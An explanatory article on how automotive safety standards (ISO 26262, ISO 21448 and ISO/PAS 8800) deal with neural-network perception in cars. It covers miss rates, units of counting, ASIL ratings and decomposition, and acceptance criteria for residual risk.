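# Functional safety standards for machine learning in road vehicles, and how they relate to statistical performance requirements

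## How learned perception works in a car and how its failures are counted

A modern car can brake automatically for a pedestrian, keep its distance from the car in front and, in some cities, drive with nobody at the wheel. These functions depend on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it. Perception today usually relies on learned components, typically neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers, as in older software.

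Car makers follow standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to support their claim that their electronics are safe. The main one, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a coding mistake. Engineers can correct the code, and they can estimate the chip's failure rate and install a second chip. A trained network fits this scheme badly because it can run as designed and still miss some share of what is in front of the car. Whether a standard built around faults can cover these errors depends first on how people count them.

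### From the camera to the brakes

Most automated vehicles follow a sequence that *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calls perceive, plan, act. A camera takes pictures, say ten a second. For each picture, a detector, normally a neural network, returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a score for the strength of the match. A tracker links the boxes from successive pictures into objects with a position, a speed and a predicted path. Planning software compares those paths with the car's own and decides whether to brake.

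The planner in such a design uses only the list, not the picture, so an object missing from the list does not affect braking. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) also treats this interface as standard. Networks trained as a single piece, from camera to driving path, are a partial exception. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that the internal signals of one such network still carried information about vehicles that its detection stage had missed.

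*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes four ways the object list can be wrong: a real object is missing (a false negative, or miss), a listed object does not exist (a false positive), the class is wrong, or a value such as position or speed is wrong. The boundaries between these errors are partly conventional. Testers accept a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, is large enough. One common threshold is 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. A box that overlaps a car by 0.65 is therefore counted as both a miss and a false positive, even though a braking system might work well with it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that large position errors are also counted twice in this way.

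If the detector misses a stopped car ahead in one frame, the brakes stay on because the tracker predicts the object's path and keeps it in the planner's view of the road. The danger comes from many misses in a row. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many for a detector that uses lidar, a laser scanner, at ten frames a second. The tracker in the study dropped an object after nine consecutive misses. Physics and simulation were then used to find the worst case for a car that begins its approach at 40 km/h and speeds up once the road appears clear. In that case, a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or about five more frames, made the crash unavoidable, for a total of 14 consecutive misses.

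The figure of 14 does not apply to other cars or speeds. In the motorway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing detection of the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs.

If a false detection, such as a phantom car, appears in one frame, many systems wait for later frames to confirm it before reacting. The simulation study *CarlaNCAP* (2025), for example, counts a pedestrian as perceived only after three consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, this wait delays braking for a real pedestrian by a fifth of a second, or about two metres at 40 km/h. If the false detection persists through the wait, it can cause an emergency stop, which mainly endangers whoever is behind. On German motorway data, Oboril and colleagues found that a false alarm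 had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and kept the brakes on hard.

If the perception system places a car too far away, or judges it to be moving faster than it is, the error acts like a miss, while placing a car too near acts like a false alarm. If the system places a stopped car too far to one side, the car can appear to be entirely outside the planned path. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures false alarms by the speed a car loses needlessly to persistent phantom objects, and misses by the hardest braking that a missed object makes necessary.

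### Recall, precision and the unit of counting

Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds. The miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist. If a set of images contains 100 pedestrians and the detector finds 96 of them but also reports 24 that are not there, recall is 96%, the miss rate is 4%, and precision is 80% (96 of 120 reported pedestrians).

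Developers can usually raise recall by accepting more false alarms. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an entry in a simulated driving contest, the first version of the braking rule triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions. It also braked in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong. Precision in that sample was 57%, and it was that high because nearly half the runs ended in a crash. In ordinary traffic, where crashes are rare, almost every intervention by the same rule would be a false alarm. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the reader knows how common real hazards were in the test.

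Recall has a different trap, which is the question of what it is a share of. Three units are in use.

- **Per image.** Every appearance in every picture counts separately. A pedestrian in view for three seconds gives a ten-per-second detector 30 chances to be right or wrong.
- **Per object encountered.** The pedestrian counts once, and what matters is whether the system responded in time.
- **Per hour of driving.** The count now also depends on how often the car meets pedestrians.

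A detector that misses 10% of appearances may still respond in time to every pedestrian if the misses are scattered, while one that misses only 1% may fail completely on one pedestrian in a hundred. Published figures use different units. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) reports a recall of 0.994 for its camera check and, separately, no missed braking in 33 staged threat sessions (the system also braked in all three sessions staged without a threat). *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) counts collisions that an ideal controller could have avoided. Its simulated system missed 75 of 140,292 such collisions when the car ahead braked, but about 24% of 34,663 when another vehicle crossed its path. These systems cannot be ranked by their recall figures, because the figures are shares of different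 things.

### Harm, hazard, risk and three sources of danger

Safety engineers use different terms to describe failures. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean online glossary, reproduces the English definitions in ISO 26262. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and ISO 26262 limits the term to sources caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. When a car fails to brake for a stopped lorry, the failure to brake is the hazard and the occupants' injuries are the harm. The risk depends on how often that happens and how badly people get hurt. A missed detection is a possible cause of a hazard, several steps before it.

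Causes come in three kinds, and the standards treat them differently. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the formal title of ISO 26262, covers two:

- **Random hardware failures** are physical breakdowns. Nobody can predict the individual event, but engineers can estimate a rate per hour for a type of part.
- **Systematic faults** are mistakes in specification, design or code. They recur whenever the same conditions recur, and a correction removes them.

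The third kind, a **functional insufficiency**, is covered by a companion standard, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022). It is a limit of specification or performance that can lead to dangerous behaviour even though nothing has broken. The circumstance on the road that exposes it, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, is called a triggering condition. The introduction to ISO 21448 gives the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example, and says that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

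The same missed detection can have any of the three causes: radiation may have flipped a bit in the processor's memory, a programmer may have swapped two image coordinates, or the network may have been trained on too few overturned lorries to recognise one. The first calls for redundant hardware, the second for a code fix, and the third perhaps for more data, another sensor or a lower speed limit. ISO 21448 acknowledges that one could treat functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it.

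### Why a fixed network has an error rate

Developers normally train a detector, freeze it and install it. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) assumes that the detector learns nothing further in operation. A frozen detector returns the same bounding boxes each time it receives the same image, apart from tiny rounding differences on some processors, so a miss is repeatable in the way a software bug is.

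A car's camera almost never records the same image twice, because light, rain, dirt on the lens and the colour of people's coats all vary. Salay and colleagues therefore treat the detector as a fixed mathematical function and driving as a random sequence of situations, which is the only source of randomness. The error rate is then the probability that the car meets a situation in which the function gives a wrong answer.

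An error rate therefore depends on both the network and the roads and conditions it is tested in. The test data in *The missing link* came from clear summer days in a small German city, and the same detector would have a different error rate in November fog. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, estimate the probability of error separately for clusters of conditions such as weather, scene, time of day and image contrast. Even within one cluster, a test score does not fully establish how reliable the network is. Czarnecki and Salay list further sources of uncertainty, including human labellers who disagree about what an image shows and sensors that sit at a slightly different angle in service than in testing.

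Part of the uncertainty comes from testing on a sample, and engineers can quantify that part. In tests by Salay and colleagues, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. The upper limits on the true miss rates, at a 99% confidence level, were 6.7% and 11.0%. At this level, if testers repeatedly drew fresh samples and calculated a range from each, about 99 ranges in 100 would contain the true rate. The 99% describes how reliable the estimation method is, not how safe the car is, and it is unrelated to the score that the detector attaches to each box.

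The crowded scenes had the lower measured miss rate, but their upper confidence limit was higher because the sample had only 67 frames. That limit is too low, because the approximation used to calculate it works poorly with only three misses. An exact calculation puts it nearer 15%. Even a very high confidence level does not account for the possibility that the sample came from roads unlike those where the car will drive.

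### Who must react when the system errs

The consequences of a miss also depend on whether a person can catch it. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sorts systems into levels by what the human and the machine each do. At Level 2 the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver supervises and has to notice and correct its errors. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the system itself must bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk condition, such as a safe stop. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the passenger's role at Level 4 as "you ride". Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*, uses Waymo's cars as the example of that level. Automatic emergency braking falls outside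 the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver in charge, but ISO includes it in the scope of ISO 21448.

Perception errors are a particular problem at Level 3 because an object missing from the object list cannot trigger a request for the driver to take over. In their own hazard table, Pavlitska and colleagues put late perception output in the worst class for controllability because they judge that no driver could override it in time. They give false obstacles a milder rating because a driver may regain control.

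### 360 misses an hour

When a car follows another along a motorway for an hour, a camera taking ten images a second captures the car ahead in 36,000 images. A detector with a 1% miss rate misses it in 360 of them. Safety electronics engineers count dangerous hardware failures per hundred million hours. A rate of 360 misses an hour is 36 billion times a rate of one failure per hundred million hours, which would seem to rule neural networks out of cars.

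The comparison fails because the hardware figure includes only failures that engineers have already judged dangerous, while the detector's miss rate includes every miss in every image. The same 1% miss rate could come from 360 isolated misses, one every ten seconds, which the tracker would bridge without disturbing the ride, or from 360 misses in a row, which would leave the car ahead out of the detector's output for 36 seconds.

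How much a perception error matters also depends on the surrounding traffic. Oboril and colleagues point out that missing a vehicle ahead may have no effect if that vehicle is pulling away. They call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision, by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or preventing a necessary one.

Getting from images to hours therefore takes a model of the tracker, the brakes and the traffic. Salay and colleagues built one for approaches to a stopped car, and it gives very different numbers for the same detector:

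| Unit | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Per image | 5.2% | Measured misses of the car ahead in ordinary scenes |
| Per approach to a stopped car | at most about 1 in 10,000 | Approaches with 14 or more misses in up to 55 frames |
| Per time step of 0.1 seconds | at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | The same, with one approach every 500 metres |

Multiplying the last row by 36,000 steps an hour gives about 0.008 events an hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. This is an upper limit, not a forecast of crashes, because in the model every approach with 14 misses ends in a collision and every junction has a stopped car. Nearly nine tenths of the limit comes from the crowded scenes, which made up 3.5% of the data, so the limit reflects the shortage of test frames more than any weakness found in testing.

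The step from the first row to the second also assumes that each miss is independent of the one before. Salay and colleagues accept this assumption for typical cars, but they write that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame too.

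## What ISO 26262 requires and where neural networks do not fit it

*The missing link* converted a detector's misses into a rate per hour. ISO 26262 also contains rates per hour, but only for random hardware failures. It sets no failure rate for software, which includes trained networks deployed in a car.

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. ISO published the first edition in 2011 and the current one in 2018. Separate parts cover the concept phase (Part 3), hardware (Part 5), software (Part 6) and the analysis of safety ratings (Part 9).

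### Rating a hazard: unintended full braking

Work under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) starts with an item definition, which describes the system and its intended function. A hazard analysis and risk assessment follows. Engineers list the ways the system could malfunction, pair each with driving situations, and rate every pair on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that are probably fatal or that people may not survive).
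- **Exposure** runs from E1 (a situation most drivers meet less than once a year) to E4 (more than 10% of driving time).
- **Controllability** runs from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could).

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO 26262 sets out the combinations in a table, but adding the digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, which is the highest level. A total of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is rated QM, for quality management, and the company's normal quality process is enough.

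Suppose an emergency braking system brakes at full force on a clear motorway at 120 km/h, with another car close behind. A rear impact at that speed can kill (S3). Motorway driving with traffic behind takes up more than a tenth of many drivers' driving time (E4), and the driver behind has little chance of stopping (C3). The three class numbers add up to 10, which makes the hazard ASIL D. Another competent team might judge that cars follow that closely for less than a tenth of driving time, which gives E3 and ASIL C. In town at 30 km/h, the same malfunction might cause only light injuries (S1, E4, C3), which gives ASIL B. These ratings are illustrative.

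The opposite failure, not braking for a pedestrian, often gets a much lower rating. A driver can still press the brake pedal, so engineers commonly treat the loss of automatic braking as controllable and rate it QM. In a car with no driver, the same failure is C3 and can reach ASIL D, even if the detector and its miss rate are identical.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers of driver assistance use this. It sets out the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its example, a driver cannot control a lane-keeping system that steers with extreme force, even with their hands on the wheel, so preventing such steering is an ASIL D task. A simple limit on steering force can do this without a camera. The driver can correct any gentler drift, so the perception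 software is usually rated QM. At Level 3 the driver is no longer watching, so every component that detects danger or reacts to it needs the high rating.

### From a safety goal to a list of methods

For each hazard with an ASIL, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car must not brake at full force unless a collision is imminent". The goal takes the ASIL of the hazard. Engineers then refine the goal into requirements on the system (cancel a false braking request within a fraction of a second), on its technical design, and on individual hardware and software components. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal or requirement it refines. In the braking example, one requirement is that the camera's detector must not report an obstacle where there is none.

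The ASIL then determines how demanding the development work must be. It also determines how independent the people checking that work must be, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Part 6 lists software methods in tables and marks each method, for each ASIL, as highly recommended ("++"), recommended ("+") or having no recommendation for or against it ("o"). The first edition's table on error handling recommended graceful degradation (continuing with reduced functions after a fault) for ASIL A and B and highly recommended it for C and D. It made no recommendation for or against running independent copies in parallel at A or B, but recommended it at C and highly recommended it at D. A team that leaves out a highly recommended method has to justify its alternative.

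### Numbers for hardware, rigour for software

Part 5 gives numerical targets for three measures of random hardware failure. The first is the rate at which such failures violate a safety goal. The second, the single-point fault metric, is roughly the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that cannot violate the goal directly, because they are harmless on their own or a safety mechanism catches them. The third, the latent-fault metric, covers faults that do harm only in combination with a second fault, and measures how well the design keeps them from going undetected.

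| ASIL | Violations of a safety goal per hour | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no target | no target | no target |
| B | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | below 10⁻⁷ | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | below 10⁻⁸ | at least 99% | at least 90% |

The values for ASIL B, and the latent-fault value for ASIL C, are recommendations. A million cars each driven 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so at the ASIL D limit the fleet would have four such violations a year for each safety goal. ISO 26262 offers the hourly figures as design guidance for comparing a new design with trusted older ones, not as a forecast of accidents.

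ISO 26262 sets no target failure rate for software. Engineers can estimate a chip's failure rate from the records of similar chips, but they cannot count the programming mistakes that reviewers and testers have missed. The standard therefore specifies methods for finding mistakes, with stricter methods at higher ASILs, and assigns no probability to the mistakes that remain.

A detector's misses fit neither of these two treatments fully. They are repeatable, like software faults, but they also occur at a rate that engineers can estimate and cannot reduce to zero.

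### Splitting an ASIL between independent elements

Few companies want to develop a whole system to ASIL D. Part 9 allows ASIL decomposition, which divides a requirement between two elements if each can satisfy it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two elements must add up to the original level. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM, and an ASIL B requirement can become A plus A or B plus QM.

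A decomposition that helps meet one safety goal can make another harder to meet. In the braking example, a camera channel and a radar channel could each carry an ASIL B requirement, with the car braking fully only when both report an obstacle. Either channel can then prevent false full braking by itself, but missed braking becomes more likely because a miss in either channel prevents full braking.

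ASIL letters describe the rigour of development, not probabilities, so engineers cannot treat two ASIL B developments as two failure rates and multiply them. Dividing the system also leaves the hardware targets unchanged, and the system as a whole must still meet the ASIL D failure rate.

Decomposition depends on the elements being independent. The scope of ISO 26262 Part 9 includes decomposition, the analysis of dependent failures, and criteria for letting elements of different ASILs share a system. To find dependent failures, engineers look for a shared power supply, code library or mistake in the requirements. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) reports earlier work that checks the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems while the car is running. Some designers use the "D plus QM" split to assign ASIL D to a simple monitor and QM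 to the neural network.

### Where a network breaks the assumptions

Part 6 follows the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements down to units of code, then test the software against its specification at each level, from the units back up. A neural network has no complete specification. The top-level requirement "identify pedestrians" is clear, and engineers can trace it to the hazard it addresses, but nobody can write rules that separate every pedestrian from everything else. Training examples take the place of those rules, and they cover only a fraction of the situations the car will encounter.

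Reviewers of ordinary software read one unit at a time, each with a name, a purpose and perhaps a hundred lines of code. A modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, and no group of them corresponds reliably to a function such as "find the legs". Retraining the network on slightly different data can also change any internal structure that engineers had identified.

Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, is also much less informative for neural networks. For ASIL D, Part 6 highly recommends a strict form called modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Coverage is useful in ordinary software because it reveals untested branches, where mistakes often remain. The code that runs a network consists mainly of multiplications and additions, repeated in loops, with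 few decisions. A single photograph of an empty car park can execute nearly all of it, so almost full coverage does not show whether the detector recognises a cyclist.

The last difficulty is correcting a network that fails a test. If an ordinary program violates a safety requirement, the programmer finds the cause, corrects it and repeats the test. When a detector misses 77 of 1,479 cars, as the one in *The missing link* did, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can retrain it with more examples. The new version may find some of the 77, but it may also miss cars that the old one found, and the evidence gathered on the old version no longer applies directly.

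Pavlitska and colleagues compare several standards against five limitations of neural networks, including poor generalisation to new data, lack of robustness and lack of explainability. In their table, ISO 26262 covers none of the five.

### What researchers found in 2017 and 2018

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) was the first method-by-method check. It reviews the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the first edition and sorts the 34 that apply to individual units by whether they work for a learned component unchanged, work after adaptation, or do not apply.

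About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained model. A walk-through, in which colleagues step through the code together, would need adapting because people cannot read the weights. Techniques that treat the component as a closed box, such as testing at the limits of the permitted inputs, carried over unchanged. Fault injection also carried over unchanged, since testers can cut connections in a network or alter its weights and observe the result.

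Most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, so the standard offered less where the risk was greatest. But the count measures applicability, not safety. A technique that applies to a network may still find few of its errors, and losing the 40% would do no harm if better techniques replaced them. To allow such replacements, Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the intent of each technique, such as making the design easier to understand, and let developers meet it by other means.

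They also wanted different rules for functions that nobody can fully specify. Developers would write partial specifications where possible (a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so the software can reject taller detections) and set requirements on the training data. At high ASILs, they doubted that more data alone could bring the error rate low enough, and called for fault tolerance, such as a second recogniser trained on different data. They advised against networks that drive end to end, from camera to steering, because such networks have no stable structure of components to assess. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 requirement by requirement, adapting each one to supervised learning and adding new ones where they found gaps.

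Industry engineers reached similar conclusions from practice. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on six workshops with Swedish companies, including the makers of Volvo cars and Volvo trucks. The participants used a camera that detects animals on the road as their example. They could not settle whether a network counts as a software unit or a larger component, what sufficient test coverage would mean for it, or which accuracy measures belong in its requirements. They also asked whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, so that the hardware targets would apply.

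*The missing link* gives an idea of what that last suggestion would involve. Its upper limit of about 0.008 dangerous events an hour is roughly 800,000 times the ASIL D target of 10⁻⁸. Even with a less cautious model, a team would need an enormous amount of data, or strong assumptions about the rest of the system, to show a rate that low.

Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, of whom 20 worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared to verify systems with machine learning. The respondents ranked simulated test cases as the most promising solution and probabilistic methods as the least. They were volunteers, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey is better evidence of safety engineers' habits at the time than of which methods work.

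### Tailoring the software part

ISO responded with a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It tailors or extends ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of AI systems, and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, and Annex F concerns identifying software units in systems built on neural networks, the question the Swedish engineers had left open. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance and impose no requirements.

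The tailoring begins by determining which standard covers each part of the system. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows this for software that estimates how much charge a battery holds. The trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while a pre-processing step without AI stays under ISO 26262 even though it belongs to the same AI system. In a camera system, the code that crops and resizes each picture would also stay under ISO 26262. For some simple kinds of AI, ISO regards ISO 26262 alone as sufficient. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) treats ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to the older standards rather than a replacement.

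ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to build its own safety argument, rather than supplying a new set of methods for meeting an ASIL with a neural network. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) objects that this makes it hard for developers to show that they have met an ASIL.

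CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, proposes to fill the gap by adding three life-cycle phases: prepare data, train model and deploy model. Each phase has properties to achieve, such as robustness or the handling of uncertainty, and a set of test methods. Each method has a rigour value, an idea borrowed from IEC 61508, and more effective methods receive a higher ASIL. *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems* (Iyenghar, 2025) presents the same line of work, developed with the two CARIAD engineers behind the proposal.

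Development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept, and one developer credits it with exposing gaps in the training data, though this is the company's own account. As in ISO 26262, the ASIL in the proposal depends on the rigour of the tests. A detector could go through the most rigorous tests available and have a well-documented miss rate of 5%, and someone would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

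### BMW's objection and what process rigour still does

Werling and colleagues see the standard's "paradigm of resolving any identified error" as the main obstacle, more than its missing list of methods. Their example is a requirement that the car detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most one metre. Current perception systems cannot meet it every time, so thorough testing will always find violations. Developers can make these rarer, but ISO 26262 gives them no way to declare the remainder acceptable. The standard accepts a residual rate only for random hardware failures. Werling and colleagues also say that they could not work out how to validate an ISO 26262 safety concept when the sensors are noisy, and that ISO/PAS 8800 does not solve the problem.

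The paper promotes BMW's own statistical framework, so its authors have an interest in finding the standards inadequate. But they have also taken a Level 3 system through release and regulatory approval, and their complaint matches the standard's stated scope. The software part of ISO 26262 excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when nothing is wrong with it.

Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to cover a detector's accuracy, and that the faults it does address still occur. The chip that runs a network can fail, and the ordinary code around the network can contain mistakes. Salay and colleagues argued that when a neuron's connections change at random during operation, the fault lies in the software that runs the network, and conventional methods apply. ISO includes systematic errors and random hardware errors in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800,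 as well as insufficiencies in a model's output.

Statistical evidence depends on this work too. A recall of 99% measured in the laboratory applies to the car on the road only if the car runs the same network, on correctly processed images and working hardware. If a software update swaps two colour channels, the figure no longer applies. The BMW paper keeps the V-model and the control of hardware and software faults, and adds an estimate of the risk that remains when both are in order. Both sides want the process, but they disagree about whether it can be sufficient for perception at Level 3 and above. BMW has the better case, because ISO 26262 has no step that leads from a known miss rate to a decision.

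### The third edition

ISO is revising the standard. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing and certification company UL expected the new edition to tailor Part 6 to machine learning and give guidelines for training data. Publication has since slipped. The British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA gave the end of 2027 as likely in *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), but another consultancy, Omnex, puts it in the second quarter of 2028 in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026). Omnex reports about 300 comments on Part 6, more than on any other part, and still lists the validation of machine learning among the gaps the committees need to address.

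A second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, on which comments closed on 3 March 2026, still says that the series covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and the draft of Part 9 still excludes nominal performance. If the published versions keep this scope, ISO 26262 will still not address a detector that misses one car in twenty while working as designed, because the detector has not malfunctioned. Detailed rules for learned components may end up outside ISO 26262. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* as a project for a full international standard. It covers general requirements for any kind of AI, with later parts for particular methods such as machine learning.

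## What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask of learned components

ISO 21448 includes a step that leads from a known miss rate to a decision, which ISO 26262 lacks. ISO published it in 2022 to address dangerous vehicle behavior that occurs even though nothing has broken. Engineers often call the subject SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". The standard applies wherever safety depends on sensors and software that interpret the surrounding traffic, with or without a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for a vehicle's AI components.

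### Analysis, modification and testing under ISO 21448

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the nine clauses that set out the work. Engineers start from a specification and list the dangerous things the vehicle could do, such as braking hard for an obstacle that does not exist. They then assess whether the people involved could generally control the situation and whether it could hurt anyone. Engineers exclude a behaviour from further analysis only if every hazard it creates is controllable or harmless. False braking remains in the analysis because the driver behind cannot always stop and a rear-end collision can injure people.

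This first check does not use the exposure scale of ISO 26262, so it can pick up hazards that ISO 26262 rates QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, describes a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception error could make the feature available on a similar road that runs beside a motorway. The paper rates this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which add up to 6 and so give a QM rating under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 still requires the team to evaluate the remaining risk, because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero. A perception network without an ASIL may therefore still need a full safety analysis.

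Engineers next search for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them. A detector trained on few night images has an insufficiency, and a pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road could trigger it. If the risk is too high, engineers change the design. They might improve a component or restrict the function to daytime. They then repeat the process from the start, because a new sensor or restriction can create new hazards.

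Once the design looks capable of reaching an acceptable risk, the team plans its tests. Engineers can test known hazardous scenarios directly, for example by putting a dummy in dark clothes on an unlit track. They cannot write tests for unknown scenarios, so the recommended methods for these include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. A hazardous event in such a test reveals a new scenario, which engineers can analyse and address. If a long drive produces no hazardous events, engineers can estimate an upper bound on how often the remaining unknown scenarios occur.

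The team then reviews the evidence, argues that the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommends for or against release. Monitoring continues after release, partly to check whether the risk estimate made at release was right.

### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

The decision to release depends on an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the level of remaining risk that the developer considers reasonable, and the validation target is the test result that would show the vehicle meets it. Suppose the criterion is at most one false emergency stop per million kilometres. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without a false stop, and that distance is the validation target. A team that relied on simulation would need a different target for the same criterion.

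ISO 21448 does not fix the criterion. It lists four principles from which a developer may draw one, and permits others:

| Principle | What makes a risk acceptable | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reducing it further would take disproportionate effort | Studies of which further measures are feasible |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB or GAME, from the French) | The new system is no riskier overall than comparable ones | Traffic statistics, or the criteria for established systems |
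| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Statistics for the target market |
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | The system prevents more harm than it causes | Estimates of harm prevented and caused |

The same system can be acceptable under one principle and unacceptable under another. Suppose an emergency braking system prevents 100 injuries a year and causes 10, so its risk balance is positive. If a cheap radar check would cut the 10 injuries to 2, the system fails ALARP until the maker installs the check. If an established system prevents as many injuries and causes only 5, the new one fails the requirement to be at least as good as what exists. MEM limits only how much the system adds to a person's risk of death, so the 100 prevented injuries don't count.

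Even a criterion based on public statistics involves judgement. In an example from an annex to ISO 21448, an emergency braking system must brake falsely no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues read this as a case of positive risk balance, although the annex names no principle. They point out that the criterion is strict because not every false braking leads to a collision, but also lenient because braking systems typically cannot prevent every rear-end collision. The annex allows for a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

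While a driver supervises, road testing can often show that a system meets such targets. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that may fail once in 1,000 hours, which a maker can check with a test fleet. At Level 3 the driver no longer catches most failures, so the acceptable failure rate is much lower. According to Betschinske and colleagues, calculating the test distance from that rate gives distances that no developer could drive. They quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving, which suggests that roughly as much road testing as for current Level 2 systems "seems appropriate" at Level 3. That is less than the calculation requires, so most of the evidence at Level 3 would have to come from sources other than road testing.

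Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed methods for reducing the distance. Every method had missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace road testing. Continental, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, funded the study and employed some of the researchers. Because a supplier would gain from cheaper testing, the negative result is more credible.

Alternatively, developers can test the components separately. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into performance figures for each component and verifying those. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard "stays vague" about how to do this and merely mentions the statistical methods they consider essential, such as simulating large numbers of random traffic situations.

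### From a vehicle requirement to requirements on a network

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), begins one level below the vehicle, with the AI system, which may contain a trained network and the code that prepares its input and processes its output. For malfunctions, its published introduction refers to relevant clauses of the ISO 26262 series without singling out any part. ISO's August 2024 draft named only Parts 4, 6 and 8, which cover system development, software and supporting processes.

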